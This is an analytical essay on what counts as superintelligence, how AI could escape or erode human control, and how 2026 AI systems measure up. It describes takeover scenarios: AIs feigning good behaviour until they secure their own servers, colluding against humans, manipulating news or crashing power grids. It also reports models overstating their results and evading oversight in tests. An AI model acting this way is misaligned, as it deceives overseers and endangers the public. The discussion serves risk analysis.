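| Memory | A system can keep far more in mind than a person and memorise large parts of the internet |
| Independence from hardware | A system can move to a better computer, perhaps while it is running |
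| Exact copying | A copy has everything the original has learned, and people can pause, back up and restart it |
| Shared learning | Copies can pass on their experience directly, without having to teach one another in words |

Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. They multiply yearly gains of 1.5 times from better hardware, 2.5 times from higher spending and 3 times from more efficient algorithms to get 11.25, then round down. At that rate, a developer who can run one copy of a system today could run ten billion in ten years, more than the human population. They warn that the real number could be much lower, because more advanced systems may need more computing power and developers may use much of it for other things.

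Digital systems have disadvantages too. Analogue computation, the kind brains use, could in principle be more energy-efficient. Genewein and colleagues also report an argument that people form deep models of the world because they communicate so slowly that they have to compress what they know. A machine that can exchange huge amounts of data may never learn to compress its knowledge this way because it may never need to.

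In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who heads Anthropic, describes millions of copies of one model, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. At 10 times human speed, a million copies would do ten million person-years of work in a year. In 11 days, they would do the 300,000 person-years of work that Genewein and colleagues' expert group would do in ten years.

But the same amount of work may not produce the same results. Amodei notes that the physical world might respond too slowly for the copies to make full use of their speed. Identical copies are also likely to share blind spots, so a million of them could all overlook the same mistake.

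Karnofsky's systems still need breadth, because he imagines AI that can do more or less anything a remote worker can. Each system is only human-level, so it would not be a superintelligence by itself. But Genewein and colleagues allow a single superintelligence to consist of millions of copies, and a group that large might well meet their standard.

Karnofsky argues that turning off the servers might not stop the AIs, because they might behave well until they had somewhere safe to run, for example by persuading or paying people to rent servers for them. By then, companies and armies might depend on AI so heavily that turning it all off would be very disruptive. He also doubts that competition between companies would help, because the AIs might prefer to cooperate with one another against humans.

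That last step is probably the weakest part of his argument, because systems from rival companies may have little in common. It is more plausible for copies of the same model. OpenAI's agents cooperated during the Hugging Face incident, although only to pass a test.

### Collections of limited systems

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that AI could reach a superintelligent level of ability without the single system that most definitions describe. In his "comprehensive AI services" model, many systems each provide a service, such as translating a text or designing an engine part, with limited time and resources. Some services combine the work of others, and some develop new services when people ask for them. In slides for a January 2019 talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he wrote that the "C" for "comprehensive" plays the same role as the "G" in AGI.

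This kind of AI could improve very quickly. One by one, services could take over the tasks involved in developing AI, such as testing algorithms and designing training methods. Each improvement would make the next one easier, as in Good's intelligence explosion, but no system would have to redesign itself.

Drexler thinks such a collection would be easier to control than a single agent. He accepts Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, but points out that a highly intelligent system could have very limited goals. A translation system could know more than any human about history, psychology and engineering and still have no aim beyond translating the sentence it is given. Acquiring money or resisting shutdown wouldn't help it translate that sentence, so it would have no reason to do either.

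Drexler warns that AI services could help malicious people, and that a badly chosen objective could make even a system with a specific job dangerous. He imagines a system with internet access and the aim of moving as much money as possible into certain accounts. It might bet that a company's share price will fall, then cause the fall by manipulating the news or crashing a power grid. Other AI services could provide the skills it lacked, so it wouldn't have to be good at most things itself.

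Drexler's collection of services is broad as a whole, though no single service is. Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence would probably include it. Morris and colleagues exclude a fixed bundle of narrow programs because it can't learn, but Drexler's collection can develop a service for a task nobody had foreseen.

Drexler also gives reasons to doubt Karnofsky's assumption that many AIs would conspire against people. Collusion is harder when there are many participants with different histories and objectives, when they can't see most of one another's actions, and when a single defector can ruin the plan. Developers could create these conditions, for instance by having varied systems criticise one another's answers. This is a good reason not to let copies of one model check each other's work, but developers may do so anyway, because running copies of the best available model is often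 cheaper than maintaining a varied collection.

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), Richard Ngo agreed that AI services might replace people in most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. For example, an AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding law as they do. But he thought the first strongly superhuman AGI would most likely be an agent with open-ended goals.

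One of his reasons is that many tasks don't divide neatly. He had to keep his overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote his reply, and he couldn't see how to split that work between one service for understanding and another for writing. Another reason is that people use the same mental abilities for most of what they do. If many services need similar abilities, it should be more efficient to build one system that has them all and learns new tasks quickly.

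He saw a dilemma for Drexler. Powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. Somebody would also have to coordinate the services, and an AI that did this well would need broad knowledge and long-term plans, the same traits that made the single agent worrying.

Ngo was right about the advantage of combining abilities. Burden and colleagues describe how GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, could add numbers, summarise texts, answer questions and write poetry, depending only on its instructions. Developers didn't need a separate system for each service. But a general model can still work on limited tasks, and GPT-3 had no open-ended goals. GPT-3 therefore supports Ngo's claim about generality much better than his claim about agents.

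### Losing control little by little

Karnofsky imagines a conflict that AI wins. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2025), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls such sudden, overwhelming events "decisive" risks and contrasts them with "accumulative" ones. In an accumulative catastrophe, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and economic disruption, build up and gradually weaken society until a shock that a healthier society would have survived causes an irreversible collapse. For example, years of AI-generated falsehoods might leave people unwilling to believe official warnings when an attack cuts off the power.

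Of all the routes, this one depends least on AI meeting the definition of superintelligence, because none of the systems involved has to be better than people at anything, let alone across most domains. A program that writes mediocre propaganda can do a lot of damage if it writes enough.

It is also the hardest to tell apart from ordinary trouble. Carlsmith argues that AI that doesn't seek power may do a lot of harm, but people should usually be able to notice, contain and correct the problem before it becomes existential. Karnofsky adds that civilisation has gone through world wars and enormous social change in little more than a century without seeming close to collapse.

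These objections are strong but not decisive, because the harms Kasirzadeh describes affect the institutions that people use to notice and correct problems, such as the press and elections. The dispute is largely about whether the harms reduce a society's ability to cope with shocks faster than repairs restore it, and nobody has measured either rate.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, they argue, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a similar argument that AI could weaken the checks people exert by refusing to work,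 choosing what to buy and voting. For example, a government that got most of its revenue from AI companies would have little to fear from a general strike.

For this to happen, AI only has to do most of people's work well enough and more cheaply. It has to do most of it because people who were still essential in many jobs would keep their bargaining power. Kulveit and colleagues therefore still assume that AI is capable across most domains, but not that it is much better than people, plans a takeover or seizes power suddenly.

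The most serious objection is that people would see this coming and choose not to let it happen, perhaps with help from AI advisers that are on their side. Drexler argues that competition may force people to let AI make fast tactical decisions, but that strategic decisions are less urgent and more important. People can evaluate an AI's strategic advice before acting on it, so they would have little to gain by giving up the final say.

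Ngo disagrees about companies. He argues that a chief executive who can't improve on an AI's advice is no longer needed. A country can keep humans in charge by law, even if that has disadvantages, but a company that does so alone may lose to its rivals. The objection is therefore more convincing for governments that act early, while voters still have power, than for individual firms. It also assumes that people would agree about what they were losing, even while many of them enjoyed cheaper goods and better services.

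### Transformative AI

Carlsmith cites Karnofsky's 2016 definition of transformative AI as AI that changes the world at least as much as the rise of farming or of industry did. Because this definition depends on AI's effects rather than its abilities, one superintelligent system, a few billion copies of a human-level system or a large collection of services could all qualify. This is a good reason for researchers, including some at CSER, to prefer the term when they discuss AI's effects on society.

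Carlsmith doesn't use transformative AI as his threshold because a transformation of that size is "the result, not the cause". AI that disempowered humanity would be transformative, but that doesn't help predict which systems could do it. A regulator can test whether a model is better than the best human hackers, but would have to wait to see whether it caused a second industrial revolution.

Dropping the comparison with humans also leaves out who could stay in control. A new source of cheap energy could transform the world while people kept control of it. Calling an AI system transformative doesn't specify whether it could act against people and outwit them.

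The term "transformative AI" can also be too demanding. An AI-designed disease that killed two million people would be a catastrophe, but it might not change how the survivors lived as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky also still needs the comparison with humans, because he has to assume that a transformative AI can do roughly what a human can before he estimates how many copies of it could exist.

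### What 272 experts consider severe

Saeri and colleagues, from the University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, asked 272 experts in 37 countries about 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then change their answers. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

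For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the next five years. They did this for a world with no new measures against AI risks and again for one with "pragmatic" and cost-effective measures. The five risks with the highest average severity were:

| Risk | Average severity, out of 5 | Chance of catastrophe with no new measures (95% interval) | With pragmatic measures |
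|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4%) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6%) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5%) | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8%) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1%) | Between 5% and 10% |

None of these risks requires an AI that is superior in most domains. "Dangerous capabilities" comes closest, but it refers to specific abilities, including deception, persuasion, weapons development and hacking, much like Carlsmith's list. Concentration of power and false information could become severe through many ordinary uses of AI. The risk of AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, the main concern of the classic argument about superintelligence, did not reach the top five. The experts still gave it about a 17% chance of causing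 a catastrophe without new measures, roughly the same chance they gave competition.

The order within the table means very little, because only 0.05 points separate the first risk from the fifth. A "catastrophe" here could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. A single severe hurricane can cost $100 billion, so these figures are not estimates of the chance of human extinction. Saeri and colleagues point out that forecasting tournaments with a much stricter threshold, around 800 million deaths, produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030.

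In the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), Neil Thompson of MIT FutureTech said that risks this high would be intolerable in mature fields such as nuclear power and aviation. The comparison is fair for deaths, but the survey doesn't separate deaths from financial losses.

Combining the percentages would also be a mistake, because the risks overlap heavily. For example, an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If those risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or about 85%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts about the combined chance, and they warn readers not to infer it.

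The panel may have been more worried than most experts. Only 20% of the invitees the researchers could track completed the survey, others nominated themselves, and each person rated only the risks in their own area. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, and 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues note that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. The experts answered before the Hugging Face incident and the cryptographic discoveries of 2026, which might have changed their minds, especially about hacking.

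MIT's survey *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives the least detail on how capable an AI would have to be to cause a catastrophe. None of its definitions compares a system's performance with that of humans. Two experts could therefore both give dangerous capabilities a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe, one because they pictured a chatbot helping a terrorist and the other because they expected a superintelligence by 2030.

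## Do the AI systems of 2026 meet the definition?

The AI systems of December 2026 meet the loosest versions of the definition but probably not the strictest. They outperform typical adults in many domains, and in mathematics they have helped to solve problems that no human specialist had been able to solve. Whether they outperform humans in most domains depends on which humans they are compared with and which list of domains is used. They probably don't outperform humans in virtually all domains, mainly because they are still poor at learning from experience and at judging research.

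### Problems that no mathematician had solved

The Riemann hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a particular function, which are closely connected to how the prime numbers are spread out. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with the company's AI model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after confirming that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and then running it through several independent checking programs.

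Only a few months earlier, an unreleased version of Claude had tried to prove the hypothesis and failed. Anthropic reported that it made progress on a related problem, raising the share of zeros proven to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

The human baseline here is everyone who worked on the problem in 167 years, which is a far more demanding standard than the best living mathematician. It isn't quite the same as the ten-year expert group that Genewein and colleagues describe, because nobody has ever organised tens of thousands of mathematicians to work on one problem.

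Claude also had help. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, whereas most of the 377 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof therefore shows that an expert working with Claude can do something that experts could not do without it. It is weaker evidence of what Claude can do alone, and if Alpöge's guidance was essential, Claude fails the "human obsolescence" test, which a system passes only when people can no longer improve its results.

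The proof is also almost unreadable. Landymore (2026) reports in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a version in ordinary mathematical language would be about 60,000 pages long, and that Alpöge thinks most of it is probably unnecessary. If finding proofs and explaining them are separate domains, the proof is evidence of superiority only in finding them.

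Other results from 2026 suggest that the proof was not a fluke. In May an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the result, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026). In September another OpenAI result showed that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* notes that this was only the second of the seven $1 million Millennium Prize Problems to be solved.

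In October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, outside reviewers Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) accepted the proof but objected that OpenAI had not properly credited the human work it rests on. The proof covers half of another Millennium Prize problem, whose other half, the "mass gap", was still open in late November.

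### "Many domains" is already true

Cybersecurity is another relevant domain. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is the first model to reach the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. A model at that level can potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. OpenAI's threshold doesn't include a human baseline, but very few people could do this. The cryptographic weaknesses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in December are further evidence of exceptional ability in a related field.

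In programming, Genewein and colleagues cite an AI that translated 500,000 lines of code into another programming language in under two weeks. They also mention one that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, an operating system that much of the internet runs on, and drafted patches for them. Even a strong team of engineers would struggle to match that speed.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* that models are "getting superhuman in many of their capabilities". CSER's forecast about "many domains" has therefore come true if models are compared with typical adults. They outperform the best specialists in far fewer domains, though mathematics would be one of them.

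The "broad range" wording in Sanders and Casar's proposed ban could cover models already on sale as well as the future machines most people associate with superintelligence.

### Where skilled people are still ahead

AI systems do less well when compared with a competent professional doing a whole job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on work that staff do at Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress. The tasks included graphic design and planning research projects, and the standards were those Epoch applies to its employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) answer "not yet" to the question of whether AI could automate the organisation.

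The 11 tasks came from one organisation, which is a small sample of the economy. The models may also do better at jobs with less variety. But a score of 65% is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI outperforms skilled adults at most kinds of office work, because an employee who met only two-thirds of the requirements would not usually count as good at the job.

AI has also had trouble inventing new methods in its own field. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked models to find a training technique as good as one in a recent human paper that the models had never seen. In the human technique, an AI teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 only 2%, although the experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The models' write-ups also overstated their results. Two newer models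 did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew about the human method, so their results were not a fair comparison.

The human baseline in this test is higher than it looks, because Owen and Bye compared the models with researchers whose idea had worked well enough to publish. Many other researchers, given the same task and budget, would probably also have fallen short. The test is good evidence that AI can't yet reliably match successful researchers at invention, but it doesn't show that AI is worse at invention than most people in the field.

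Judging research may be harder for AI than doing it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' verdicts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60% on 92 pairs, so even the best model was barely distinguishable from guessing. Sarah Wang reran the test on newer models in November 2026 and found that two scored near chance and one scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*).

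This test treats the experts as correct. A model with better judgement than the experts would lose points every time it rightly disagreed with them, so no result could show that its judgement was superhuman. Still, such disagreement seems an unlikely explanation for scores this close to chance.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* describes a similar division of work at AI companies. AI agents write code, run experiments and sometimes propose their own ideas, while people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. If AI research counts as one domain, AI may be ahead of people in some parts of it and behind in deciding what to research.

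### What the AGI score measures

The paper by Hendrycks and colleagues is useful for the "most" version of the definition because it lists ten areas of ability. They took these from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists built from more than a century of test results. Each area contains narrower abilities, which they test by adapting tests that psychologists give to people. Each area counts for ten points, and a total of 100 would mean AGI.

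| Area | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Explain a historical event | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understand a long text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated rule | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just seen | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | Remember a user's corrections | 0 | 0 |
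| Retrieving long-term memories | Recall facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Spot what is wrong with a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | React quickly to a signal | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 gained 30 points over GPT-4, and more than half of the gain came from reasoning, mathematics and hearing. It gained nothing in three areas, including both kinds of long-term memory.

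There seems to be no score for a 2026 model. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) relied on the old figures. Those figures are out of date, so 57% is not a reliable score for today's systems.

The score also stops at the level of a well-educated adult. GPT-5 already had full marks in mathematics, where the test covers school subjects such as algebra and calculus, so a model that proved the Riemann hypothesis would score no higher. Because a total of 100 would show only that a system had matched an educated adult in all ten areas, the score can rule out superintelligence but can't confirm it.

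The total can also hide a missing ability, as Fourati objected. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system unable to retain anything between sessions is generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the total could mislead for this reason and recommend reporting all ten scores.

The paper adopts Bostrom's 2014 definition of superintelligence, which is much stricter than the wording on CSER's web page. Jaan Tallinn, one of the paper's 33 authors, gives CSER as his affiliation, but a paper with so many authors is hard to treat as a statement by the centre.

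### Does AI already have human-level general intelligence?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the press briefing for GPT-6 Astra with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". He told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, agreed a few days later. Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but said it was "sort of" here, according to the technology magazine Information Age.

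There is a serious argument for Brockman's view. Astra can lay out a circuit board, format a legal contract, build a computer game and draft a tax return, and hardly anyone can do all of these. It has gaps, but so does every person, and people who can't draw or do long division still count as generally intelligent. On this view, critics hold machines to a standard that no individual human meets. The 100-point scale of Hendrycks and colleagues partly has this problem, because they describe full marks as mastery across every area, not the level of an ordinary graduate.

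Astra's results also weaken the objection that AI only repeats what was in its training data. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 99.9%, and that it needed fewer moves than a typical human on 96% of levels. To define "typical", ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public with no special skill at puzzles and took the median number of moves among those who completed each level. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% earlier in 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

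ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of life. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he would "eat my hat" if Astra didn't fail at trivial things that an eight-year-old can do. He is probably right, but a system could fail at some of these things and still outperform humans across most domains. People also fail at things that are trivial for a computer, such as remembering a twenty-digit number.

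A better reply is that some weaknesses matter more than others. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose power depends on its worst part. They also warn of "capability contortions", in which a strength hides a weakness. For example, a model that can't form lasting memories may reread a very long record of earlier work each time, which looks like memory until the record becomes too long.

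Astra's scores fit this description fairly well. It scored 99.9% in a setup that preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long histories. In ARC Prize's standard setup, where Astra had to decide for itself what to write down, its best score was 62.7%. Memory management therefore made a large difference, even in a short game.

The evidence is worse for learning over longer periods. Epoch AI had models play the card game Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times each, with access to the rulebook and the ability to take notes. People may need dozens of attempts to master the game. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no improvement, and all stayed far below the expert human score of 20 out of 21. Newer models have since replaced these three, and weaknesses in AI can disappear within months. Mantell and Stewart report that in half a year the best models went from struggling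 to beat Slay the Spire, another difficult game, to winning over 90% of runs.

Under a definition based on performance, a system that does a task through a workaround should still count as doing it, so Astra's win over ordinary people at ARC-AGI-3 counts. The models that played Earthborne Rangers also had a workaround, their notes, but it didn't help them. The argument from uneven ability is strongest for tasks like this game, where nobody has yet found a substitute for the missing skill.

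Others think the debate can't be settled because the claim is too vague. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney responded to OpenAI's phrase "generally smarter than humans" by asking, "Which humans? Smarter at what?" Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of AI companies, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* replies that the critics have made their standard for AGI harder to meet. Marcus helped Hendrycks and colleagues write the definition, but he now points to ten requirements from a bet, several of which look more like tests for superintelligence.

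Much of the disagreement disappears once the human baseline is explicit. Todd points out in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire specialists, not randomly selected people. Astra has a good claim to be AGI when compared with a random adult. But the 2025 update of the levels framework, which uses skilled adults as the baseline, still rated AI "emerging" and not yet "competent". That rating predates Astra and may now be too low for programming or mathematics, but Epoch's results suggest it is not obviously wrong for professional work as a whole.

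### The verdict for each version

| Version | Human baseline | Do the best systems of 2026 meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Many" domains | Typical adults | Yes |
| "Many" domains | The best specialists | Perhaps; mathematics is the clearest case |
| "Most" domains | Typical adults | Probably for office tasks, unclear for basic mental abilities |
| "Most" domains | Skilled professionals | Probably not |
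| "Most" domains | Every human | No |
| "Virtually all" domains | Typical adults | Probably not, because of learning and memory |
| "Virtually all" domains | A ten-year group of experts | No |

The choice of list affects the third row most. A list of office tasks gives AI credit for contracts, reports, programs and translations. The list by Hendrycks and colleagues has only one entry for mathematics and one for reading and writing, but three for memory. Neither list is wrong, since the first describes what people do at work and the second describes the abilities they use to do it. Measuring breadth separately from strength would help to describe a system like Astra, but it wouldn't settle which list to use.

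### Why METR thought the risk was low

In October 2026, METR published a review of the section *Misalignment in high-stakes settings* in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic claimed that, as of July, there was a low risk of its models causing catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals that conflict with human ones. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training would have stopped a more capable model. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

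METR was also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version of the review led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

So a model can help a team prove the Riemann hypothesis and still be too limited to cause a catastrophe by itself. This supports the view that the number of domains in which AI outperforms humans is a poor measure of how dangerous it is. According to Axios, the 2026 International AI Safety Report similarly concluded that AI would have to get much better at long-term planning, hiding its actions, evading oversight and resisting shutdown before humans could lose control of it.

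Limited capability is not lasting protection, though. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.3 to 3 times, but METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research. If that continues, the main reason for thinking the risk was low in July could soon no longer hold. OpenAI has acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, although the model still seemed to struggle to hide the reasoning it needs for complex tasks.

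### How wording moves forecasts

Forecasts of when later systems will meet the stricter definitions depend heavily on the question asked. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the survey of 2,778 AI researchers that Ó hÉigeartaigh cites, asked different groups about two milestones. It gives a 50% chance by 2047 that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The chance that machines could fully automate every occupation reaches 50% only in 2116.

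The two forecasts are 69 years apart, although they describe almost the same thing. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply should also be able to do every job. Neither question was about whether employers would replace anyone. The order of the questions may explain part of the gap, because the people who forecast full automation had first considered particular occupations, including one they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about a surgeon probably makes automation seem further away than thinking about "tasks" does.

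The survey is now mainly of historical interest because its respondents answered in late 2023, when their forecasts were already changing quickly. A year earlier, the dates had been 2060 and 2164.

In a newer survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a milestone closer to superintelligence, AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. It polled experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events, in April and May 2026. Assuming that AI reaches this milestone by the end of the century, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

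Each part of that wording affects the date. "Every" means that a single occupation in which AI still falls short can delay the milestone by years, and "90th-percentile professionals" is a far higher baseline than a typical adult. Leaving out physical work brings the date forward, because the milestone no longer depends on progress in robotics.

The condition also makes the date earlier. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance of reaching the milestone this century and, if that happens, a 50% chance that it happens by 2050. The forecaster's overall probability for 2050 is 40%, so it reaches 50% only at a later date. Quoting 2050 without the condition therefore overstates the panel's confidence.

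However, the panel answered before Astra and most of the mathematical results of 2026, so its members might give earlier dates now.

These dates are later than those given by people who say AGI is here or nearly here. Todd reports that Demis Hassabis said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years, and Brockman thought it had arrived by September. Brockman and the panel could both be right, because he may be describing a system broadly as capable as an ordinary adult, while the panel's milestone is a system that beats excellent professionals in every office job. Even that milestone falls short of most definitions of superintelligence, since nearly a tenth of the people in each profession would still outperform a machine at the 91st percentile.
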